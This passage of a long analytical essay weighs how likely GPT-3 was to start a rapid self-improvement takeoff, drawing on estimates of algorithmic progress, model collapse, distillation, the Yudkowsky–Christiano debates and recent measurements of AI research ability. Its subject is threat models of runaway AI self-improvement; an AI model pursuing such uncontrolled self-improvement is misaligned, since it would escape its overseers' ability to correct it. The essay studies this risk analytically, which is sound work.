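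Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computation per researcher, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1. But the companies' best models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. They therefore repeated the estimate, counting experiments of that size instead of raw computation. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers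 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The 27 data points, one per company per year, are too few to show which version is right. The weakest input is the amount of computation used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of the computation for research and development and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would affect the results little, but if the ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong, particularly the second.

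A shortage of machines would matter less if small experiments predicted large ones well. A company that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many on the same machines. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, a fixed advantage like this does not remove the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

Even with plenty of machines, a burst of progress can stall because AI improves only one part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two procedures that each use half the computation, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that one infinitely fast would only double overall efficiency. If GPT-3 had been lucky enough to find one good improvement, anyone should have expected a small growth spurt at most.

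### Learning from its own output

GPT-3 learns from text and produces text, so in principle it could write its own training data. This would be a shorter route to self-improvement, and it seems to need no research.

A model does not improve merely by training a successor to copy it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a successor which learns its predecessor's output perfectly will produce the same output. An imperfect copy will be different, but there is no reason for it to be better, and it may well be worse because rare parts of the output are easily lost. Suppose a word makes up a thousandth of a model's output, and the successor learns from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the word never appears in the sample. If the successor matches the sample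 exactly, it will never use the word, and neither will any model that learns from it. Researchers call this kind of decay over generations model collapse.

How much harm comes from training on generated text depends on the procedure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work in which even a tiny fraction of generated text was enough to stop larger training sets from helping. Zenil and colleagues are more cautious, noting that replacing real data with generated text can do a lot of damage, but that adding generated text to the real data can give very different results.

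They also argue that the share of real data from outside can fall towards zero over the generations, provided it falls slowly enough. In their simplest model, each round mixes in some real data and removes the same share of the remaining error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 99 rounds is a hundredth of what it was, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they fall too fast, and more than half the error always remains.

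Real data can stop the decay, but to surpass its teacher, a model also needs some independent way to tell better answers from worse ones. This is easy to arrange for tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many answers, a program keeps the ones that pass the check, and the model trains on those. The check adds information the model lacked, which is why the unit tests picked out so many more correct programs than Codex's own probabilities did. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the software around its language model, also relies on outside tests to keep improving.

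Without a check, the gains run out quickly. In Self-Refine, a method Zhang and colleagues describe, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but this stops helping after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after trying.

Even with a way to check its answers, GPT-3 would have had trouble, because the loop needs some correct answers to train on. At Codex's success rate of 28.8 per cent, about one in every three or four attempts produces a correct program, but at GPT-3's near-zero score there might have been almost nothing to train on. Arithmetic would have been more promising, because GPT-3 could already do most three-digit additions and a calculator could have checked its answers. This training might have made GPT-3 very good at arithmetic,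 but that would not have helped it much in designing a language model.

Both 2026 papers also make broader claims about the limits of language models. Zenil and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next token does not by itself produce Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that could have generated the data and favours short ones. They also tested 26 language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on sequences generated by simple programs. None met a standard that a predictor of this general kind is guaranteed to meet. But their case against self-improvement applies to models that only imitate text. They accept that a neural network that proposes explicit programs and tests them could do better, and they say their thesis is narrower than a universal proof of impossibility. Their theory would not rule out self-improvement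 by GPT-3 with a set of unit tests, though GPT-3's inability to write the programs would.

Zhang and colleagues start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They suggest that the equivalent threshold for language models is introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate one's own operation and choose what to change. They use a theorem about programs that can obtain their own code to prove that a program able to modify itself in this way can exist. They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. They hypothesize, but do not claim to have proved, that language models need to cross such a threshold.

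GPT-3 would certainly fall short of that standard, since it has no access to its own parameters. But building a better successor probably does not require so much self-knowledge. OpenAI's engineers got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 without knowing what most of the individual parameters did. They also did not need a general procedure for recognising improvements, because they could train the larger model and measure its performance.

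## What GPT-3's training compute buys with later algorithms

In reading C, a new model is trained with GPT-3's training compute and later algorithms, so GPT-3's failings as a researcher are weak evidence about whether the new model could start a takeoff. The probability that it could can rise from year to year as algorithms improve, even if no one builds a larger computer.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but, as Epoch AI notes, does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. From the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or 32 to about 3,100 over five years. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and train it further, and no takeoff from it is known. Anyone who gives C a substantial probability must therefore be assuming better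 methods than those of 2025, or a use of those methods that nobody has tried.

### How researchers measure better algorithms

If a new method reaches the old performance with half the operations, a developer who adopts it gains as much as one who keeps the old method and doubles the budget. Researchers express this as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

The best-known estimate of the gain is about 3 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected data on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's parameters N, its training tokens D and its error L in predicting a test text. They fitted an equation that amounts to

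L = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

where t is the number of years since the base year, and g and h are the yearly gains in how well models use parameters and data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by g × h a year on a fixed budget. The central result was a doubling every 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The paper's first author later conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is false, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

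Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They put many tests on a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test, and assumed that

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes. The result depends heavily on k. Suppose next year's model scores 8 points more with the same compute. If k is 10, the better methods are equivalent to about 6 times as much compute (10^0.8). If k is 5, they are equivalent to about 40 times as much. The paper's main estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with an interval from 2 to 50 across different model families.

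Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated this more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of levels on an index of test scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year. A mean weighted towards levels with more models was about 60. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000, and Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

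The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. The models Scher examined had also gained from post-training, in which a model may learn to reason at length before answering, but the compute figures mostly leave post-training out. They also omit the extra compute that long reasoning takes each time someone uses the model. Developers of recent models have also had more opportunity to train for the tests. All three factors make the fall in compute look steeper.

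### One GPT-4, twenty or a thousand

GPT-4 is a useful unit for these gains because it was a much larger model than GPT-3 and did not start a takeoff. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but outsiders usually put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than sixty times GPT-3's. OpenAI finished training it in 2022, so the comparison should count only later improvements. Four years of them, from 2022 to 2026, would do the following for GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10²³ operations:

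| Gain per year | Estimate | Gain over four years | Effective compute, 2022 methods | Equivalent in GPT-4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 81 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | about 1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1,296 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | about 20 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 65,536 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | about 1,000 |

At a factor of 60 a year, the answer would be about 200,000 GPT-4s. Errors in the yearly rate compound over four years, so even the 2024 paper's interval of 1.8 to 6.3 a year gives anything from a sixth of a GPT-4 to about 26. An optimist who believes the first row can say that people have already tried this much effective compute without a takeoff, while a pessimist who believes the last row will treat reading C much like reading D, with its enormous successor.

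Scher forecast that by the end of September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model from 2025, using 1.9 × 10²³ training operations instead of 3.8 × 10²⁴. A commenter who thought the method unreliable still made a similar forecast of 3 × 10²³, almost exactly GPT-3's training compute.

### Gains that need a larger budget

The table assumes that an improvement multiplies every compute budget by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found good reason to doubt this. They trained a small Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, and removed recent improvements to measure the effect of each. Most multiplied effective compute by less than 2, and all of them together by less than 10. With generous allowances for the changes they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100. The 2024 paper's rate,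 extended over nine years, implies a factor of 22,000.

They found much of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that works through a text one token at a time, and the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6.

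GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a new model with its budget can't gain the factor of 352 again. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to just under 10. The factor for better balance comes from training a smaller model on more tokens. OpenAI gave GPT-3 fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and the rule of thumb since 2022 has been about twenty. Solving 6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10²³, where N is the number of parameters, gives a model of 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens for the same compute.

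A factor of 10 is probably too low as a total, because the study stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training and most improvements in data. The study also extrapolates from very small experiments. But it shows how a yearly rate can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a field that switches to Transformers once, discovers nothing afterwards and only buys more computers. Its measured efficiency still rises every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Under reading C the budget stays fixed, so that growth doesn't occur. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of 10.

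Better data does help at a fixed compute budget, and Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks it matters more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year. Four years of progress at that rate would make GPT-3's compute budget equivalent to a tenth of GPT-4's. This estimate is pessimistic, because Patel and Han's largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3 and some improvements only help at scale. But they suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, so the factor of 12 might shrink in a larger run.

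Ho and colleagues (2024) warn against applying their trend to extreme cases. They say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods can bring an extremely small model up to the level of a much larger one. GPT-3's training budget isn't extremely small, but the last row of the table equates it with one 65,000 times its size.

### Compute on somebody else's bill

A small model can reach a high score with little training compute if developers train it on the outputs of a larger one. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But the usual figures for a student's training compute leave out the compute used to train its teacher. The figure for gpt-oss-20b may also leave this out, since that model could have learned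 from one of OpenAI's larger models.

Anyone estimating the probability of C therefore has to decide whether to count the teacher's compute against the budget. If it counts, much of the gain in the highest estimates may disappear. If it doesn't, C gets easier but becomes a strange thing to worry about, because a teacher that could teach a student to start a takeoff could have started one sooner itself. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't take anyone beyond the best existing model.

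Scher's rates have the same limitation even without distillation. They measure catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach a capability level falls once somebody has reached it. We can't use any catch-up rate to predict when a training run with GPT-3's compute would reach a level that no larger run has reached.

### The overhang of 2020

In the summer of 2020, the more common fear was that the money and machines to build a much stronger AI were already available. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from that July, defines an overhang as a period in which people could have built transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. In this scenario, when somebody does build it, it is far more capable than anyone expected.

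The post's case was mostly financial. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $15 million, including labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. The writer thought spending a billion dollars on a model a hundred times larger was "entirely plausible right now" and expected such projects within months. The post also lists obstacles. Engineers would have to connect hundreds of thousands of processors instead of hundreds, and a few companies scaling up at once could use up Nvidia's supply. Even if a model a thousand times larger could design better algorithms and hardware, the writer expected something like Christiano's slow takeoff.

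Companies did have unused money and spent it, but more slowly than feared in the post. It took about two years to reach sixty times GPT-3's compute, with GPT-4. One commenter had asked why Google, which invented the Transformer, hadn't already built such a model in secret. Another replied that Google's laboratories didn't believe scale was enough, and reported two years later that the laboratories had moved a long way towards believing it was.

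All this makes reading D more probable but barely changes the probability of C. C would require a far better algorithm that nobody has found, for which 3 × 10²³ operations are already plenty.

### The argument from the brain

The human brain is the best evidence that such an algorithm might exist. A common guess is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would match the brain, though estimates differ by orders of magnitude. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute amounts to ten years of brain activity, enough for a child to learn to talk, read and do long division. At 10¹⁴ operations a second it would be a hundred years, and at 10¹⁷ about five weeks.

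The child also learns from far less language, having heard perhaps a hundred million words by age ten, whereas GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI has become much better at learning from little data, and thinks developers have mostly supplied more and better data instead. If so, continuing the trend in language models would not reach the brain's efficiency, and reaching it would require a different approach.

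Byrnes argued in 2025 that superintelligence will come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the way the brain learns. He says such a system would not depend on training data for its abilities, and an efficient version would need very little compute to get from a random start to human level. Researchers could then test new versions quickly and cheaply. He also believes that people who work on a given machine-learning task soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. If so, few large gains remain for a language model with GPT-3's budget, but a new algorithm would approach its best form soon after it first worked, which is why he expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks the history of language models fits this view, though he calls the analogy weak evidence.

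Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that he saw about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 32 of them would need nearly four months to repeat GPT-3's training, which puts his estimate on GPT-3's scale of compute. He said the estimate was not very stable, and that he might go a little higher out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely.

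His main objection is that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. The first brain-like AI would probably waste a lot of compute and so appear on a large machine, even if a polished version might need little. Another commenter said this would hold even if 10¹⁸ operations were eventually enough to train a system to human level. Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence that favors gradual progress by a factor of about two. That moves the log-odds by only 0.3, so it should not change the mind of anyone confident in Byrnes's view.

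The 3 per cent covers any algorithm a small team might find, and Byrnes does not expect language models to reach superintelligence at any size. Readers who find him convincing should raise their probability that some AI with GPT-3's training compute takes off, but they have no reason to raise it for GPT-3 itself or for a better language model trained with the same compute.

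## Would the change come suddenly? Two views and the evidence from larger models

GPT-3 could do almost none of the work of AI research, so it could have started a takeoff within a year only if there was a sharp threshold just above its level. In September 2021, sixteen months after OpenAI announced the model, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in an online chat about whether such thresholds are likely in AI. Both men worried about advanced AI, and neither thought GPT-3 would take off. They disagreed about how capable AI would be and how much it would already be doing in the world when rapid self-improvement began.

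### A threshold or a slope

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, and it grows if they produce 1,001. Two such piles are nearly identical, but if each starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the first reaction has almost certainly stopped and the second has about 22 million neutrons. Christiano had written in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. This did not reassure Yudkowsky, because the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier.

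The comparison shows that a tiny change can determine whether a process grows, but not that the growth is fast. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001 in the next generation, their number doubles in about 690 generations, which takes little time in a nuclear pile. If an AI needed three months to produce a successor, doubling at the same rate per generation would take more than 170 years. A sudden takeoff would require AI to get well past the threshold soon after reaching it.

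Yudkowsky expects the change to come suddenly because he thinks general intelligence is a single ability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised this view in the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky as saying that AI will go from having none of what we might call general cognition to having at least as much as people, with nothing in between. On this view, rats and chimpanzees are impressive in some ways but don't have it. On the opposing view, which Shah attributed to Christiano, there is no such single ability. AI acquires methods that are more and more widely useful, and its effect on the world grows with them.

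Christiano did not think GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality". He expected models of its kind to improve gradually until they could do AI research as well as people. His main argument was that AI overtakes human researchers when it contributes about as much to progress as they do, so progress at that point can't be much faster than it was before. If the AI that overtook people could double its abilities in ten seconds, some earlier AI that needed a few months would have overtaken them already.

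In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI progress at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Christiano put rough numbers on this for the case in which AI can simply replace researchers. In his example, AI output doubles once a year while people do the work. After AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, ten of them, or a thousandfold gain, take just under twelve months. So Christiano's slope can also end in a takeoff that meets the twelve-month limit in the working version of A. His argument rules out a takeoff that starts from a system contributing almost nothing to research, as GPT-3 did.

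He made an exception for cases where people refuse to use AI for research and then change their minds, because its contribution can then jump overnight. GPT-3 wouldn't have caused such a jump, since it would have contributed very little even if every laboratory had used it.

In the transcript of his discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts. He said human history had at least one, in communication or culture, and thought the story of AI only looks simpler because nobody knows it yet. Ngo answered that people will do whatever an AI can't, so its effect on the world should have few thresholds. Yudkowsky also expected weaker AI to add only a little to what people already do, but he thought this would end once an AI could bypass the human economy entirely. His argument is a fair reason not to rule out thresholds,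 but it is not evidence that one lies just above GPT-3.

### How low could the edge be?

Tallinn and Yudkowsky came closer to addressing that question. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, pictured possible minds as a landscape with a pit in it. An AI may first move down a slide as more computation and training steadily improve it. If it slides far enough, it falls over an edge into the pit, meaning it improves itself all the way to superintelligence.

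Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would start a rapid self-improvement takeoff. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely have started one, given faster thinking, access to his own source code and the ability to experiment on copies of himself. Yudkowsky was less and less sure below that level, but thought people noticeably less clever might manage it too. An AI made of parts that are easy to test separately might even begin to take off while it was in some sense dumber than a person. He added that his uncertainty was not evidence that the threshold for takeoff is high. Tallinn agreed that the threshold might be very sharp, but thought there was a limit to how sharp, because the human genome seems to have ended up right at it. That would be quite a coincidence if the threshold were extremely narrow.

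Somebody who doesn't know where the threshold is has to spread their probability over a range of levels, and may put a little of it on GPT-3's level. Yudkowsky's range seems to start well above that level. Ngo suggested to him that GPT-3 might discuss abstract science better than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had read more but understood less. He said that with enough pay and practice, that person could learn to multiply six-digit numbers, which GPT-3 couldn't do, and to write better nonsense about economics. He called GPT-3 "Not Science Yet", and said that rearranging scientific sentences has little to do with being able to invent a handaxe when nobody has seen one.

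Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence against his own view. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI when it built the model and now runs Anthropic, had more or less predicted that scaling would work, and Yudkowsky thought he deserved credit for that. But Yudkowsky remained unconvinced that the same design with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a person.

### A billion years of GPT-3

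Christiano suggested measuring an AI by how long it would take to foom on its own. He and his colleagues agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Christiano expected years to pass between them, but Yudkowsky was not convinced. Christiano roughly guessed that the time needed to foom might halve every year.

If that guess also holds for the past, and an AI built thirty years after GPT-3 can foom in one year, then GPT-3 would need 2³⁰ years, or about a billion. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 would foom even with 2³⁰ times as long to think, and Cotra and Christiano agreed. Christiano said it would just keep putting out one web page after another, and he expected diminishing returns from so much extra computation.

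Cotra then worked out where Yudkowsky and Christiano differed. Below some level of ability, an AI never fooms, however long it runs, so the time it needs to foom is infinite. Yudkowsky expected that time to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something very long and then shrink from there. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

About an hour later, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's view of brains sounded like one that would make it "much more likely that GPT-3 would foom in a billion years". He guessed that Christiano would still consider this unlikely, but would give it a probability about five orders of magnitude higher than Yudkowsky would, before either of them allowed for overconfidence. He did not state either probability. A takeoff within a billion years is also a far easier condition to meet than reading A, which gives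 GPT-3 and its successors twelve months.

The man who expects a sudden takeoff gives GPT-3 the smaller chance, which fits his view. If a machine must pass a sharp threshold before it can do AI research at all, GPT-3 is clearly below it, and a billion years won't help. Even a very poor researcher might eventually make progress if research ability increases gradually instead.

### Elephants and chimpanzees

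Yudkowsky's remark was part of an argument about brains. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, yet they have not gone 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. He argued that natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so a small change must have brought many abilities at once. He doubted that the change was mainly one of size. If bigger brains were enough, elephants and large dinosaurs could have supported them more easily than our ancestors could, because a brain of a given size uses a smaller share of a large body's energy.

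Christiano thought size, or more of the same sort of change already under way in primates, explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and people. He noted that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever for animals. He guessed that, left alone, elephants would have produced a clever descendant within perhaps 100 million years and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions, so primates were merely first. Yudkowsky connected this view to GPT-3, since someone who believes that about elephants can also imagine GPT-3 making progress over a billion years.

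Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work had influenced both Christiano and Cotra, told Yudkowsky that weight is a poor measure of a brain because animals pack their neurons differently. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, but the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex, the part most involved in thought. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, so a rodent with ten times the neurons would need a brain 40 times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.1, so ten times the neurons would need a brain about 13 times as heavy. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, where they probably help to control the trunk. People have three times as many neurons in the cortex as elephants do.

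These figures are a fairly good answer to the objection about elephants. Shulman's other evidence is weaker. Among people, brain volume and measured cognitive ability correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so most of the variation in ability must come from something else. He suggested that some of it might come from how long people learn and what they pay attention to, just as a neural network's abilities depend on its training as well as its size. Shulman and Yudkowsky did not settle the matter, and Shulman said only that he leaned towards scale.

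This disagreement matters more for reading D, which concerns a much larger successor, than for GPT-3 itself. If humans are mostly scaled-up chimpanzees, a scaled-up GPT-3 might become a good researcher. But chimpanzees can't do research under either view, so the analogy doesn't suggest that GPT-3 could at its current size.

Christiano also doubted that evolution is a good guide to the speed of change. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for general usefulness, so their usefulness could jump when a change selected for other reasons happened to increase it. AI companies try to make each model more useful than the last, so they should find such gains early. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the best example anyone has. In his view, evolution showed that small design changes can open up a huge range of abilities, whatever it was selecting for.

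### AlphaGo and older inventions

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Yudkowsky often uses it as an example of AI advancing faster than forecasters expected. He told Christiano that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of winning, and that he had not disagreed at the time.

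The 20 per cent figure appears to be wrong. On 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 per cent chance, and those on Metaculus gave it 64. Both figures had been fairly stable for about a month. Yudkowsky may have had some other forecast in mind, but nobody has produced it. Shulman bet on AlphaGo, partly because of the earlier trend in Go programs and partly because an earlier version had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui.

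The surprise came in January 2016, when DeepMind announced the result against Fan Hui. Bostrom had written in 2014 that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the usual rate. Christiano tried to estimate how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of normal progress. He first put it about six years ahead of schedule, then revised that to about ten after checking the Elo figures and allowing for better hardware.

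Ten years is a big jump, and the same jump in AI research from 2020 would have been alarming. Christiano attributed the jump in Go to the fact that hardly anyone had been spending money on it. Progress can jump when a large laboratory enters a field where most of the work has been done by individual programmers, and it becomes smoother as more groups enter. He granted that AI would improve AI extremely fast if it did so the way AlphaZero improved at Go. But AlphaZero could play itself millions of times, and the rules determined exactly who had won. GPT-3 had no comparable way to check whether a change would make a better language model.

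Yudkowsky's other examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, which both came from small projects while larger industries worked on other things. Christiano replied that the aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much. Shulman thought AI Impacts' collection of historical trends supported Christiano. Nuclear weapons are near the extreme of that collection, and even their largest gains in destructive power per dollar came over the decade after the first bombs, with the hydrogen bomb. He saw no software trend in which ten years of progress often happened in one year.

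Although Christiano argued against a sudden change, he gave about a 30 per cent chance to a fast takeoff by his own test of economic growth, and 10 to 20 per cent to something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky describes. Both figures are about AI at some time in the future, not GPT-3. A person certain of Yudkowsky's picture would be only five to ten times as confident in it as Christiano was, which accounts for at most one of the five orders of magnitude in Yudkowsky's guess. The other four must come from what each picture implies about GPT-3.

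### What larger models have done since

The two sides had trouble agreeing on a test. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating every human at it, but Christiano wanted numbers. Shulman said he would start to believe in Yudkowsky's world if one local discovery suddenly reduced the error of AI systems on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition. In their next exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky were still discussing single results. Yudkowsky called one a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano. Another was a program called EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, and Yudkowsky thought this would refute Christiano's view of current AI if true.

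METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now provides a better record. It measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent in a correction. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

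The horizon has grown by a large factor over many releases, as Christiano led people to expect. Its growth has also sped up, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Scores on some tests have risen much more abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for leading models in March 2026 and 62.7 per cent in September. That looks like Yudkowsky's shrinking gap between barely managing a task and mastering it. Neither record settles the dispute, since Yudkowsky allows for a long period of gradual progress before a sudden jump.

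AI's share of research bears more directly on the question. Christiano predicted in 2021 that AI would automate AI research gradually, before anything drastic happened. When he spoke of AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of this work, so the exact figures are open to some doubt. The rise is still striking, and so far Christiano has been right about the order of events.

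AI now helps more with research, but this has not yet produced a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop gain for 2026 at a little under 0.6, well short of the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that agents now lack research judgement rather than engineering skill, whereas GPT-3 could barely write a working function.

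The evidence fits Yudkowsky's idea of general intelligence less well. He told Ngo he suspected that systems without much of it would be worse at science than even a quite unintelligent person. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the unchecked ones could contain errors. Either the model has the general intelligence Yudkowsky meant and this did not immediately lead to a takeoff, or AI can get much further without it than he expected. He could reply that mathematics is a special case because a program can check the answers, and he did expect AI to do well where it can practise against itself or learn from a huge collection of examples.

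### From stronger models to GPT-3

The larger models are far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything a self-improvement loop needs. They write better code and can work on one problem for hours, and companies have given them tools and enormous amounts of computation. None is known to have started a takeoff. If GPT-3 could have started one, these models should have been able to as well, so GPT-3 very probably could not.

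The comparison has to be based on ability rather than size, because a bigger model can be less capable. The later models beat GPT-3 on direct tests of the relevant skills, starting with Codex, which solved programming problems that GPT-3 could not.

How far this should lower a probability depends on two doubts. Today's best models might be able to take off and simply not have done so yet. GPT-3 might also have had some useful quality that its successors lost. The chance that GPT-3 could take off is

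P(stronger models could) × P(GPT-3 could, if they could) + P(GPT-3 could and they couldn't)

Suppose, for illustration, that the best current models have a 1 per cent chance of being able to take off, and that if they can, the chance that GPT-3 could too is one in ten thousand. Suppose also that the chance that GPT-3 could take off but the best current models could not is one in ten million. The total probability for GPT-3 is then about 1.1 in a million. Most of the reduction comes from the one in ten thousand, which depends on how much weaker GPT-3 is. The absence of a takeoff so far accounts only for the 1 per cent, which a more cautious person might put at 10 per cent or higher.

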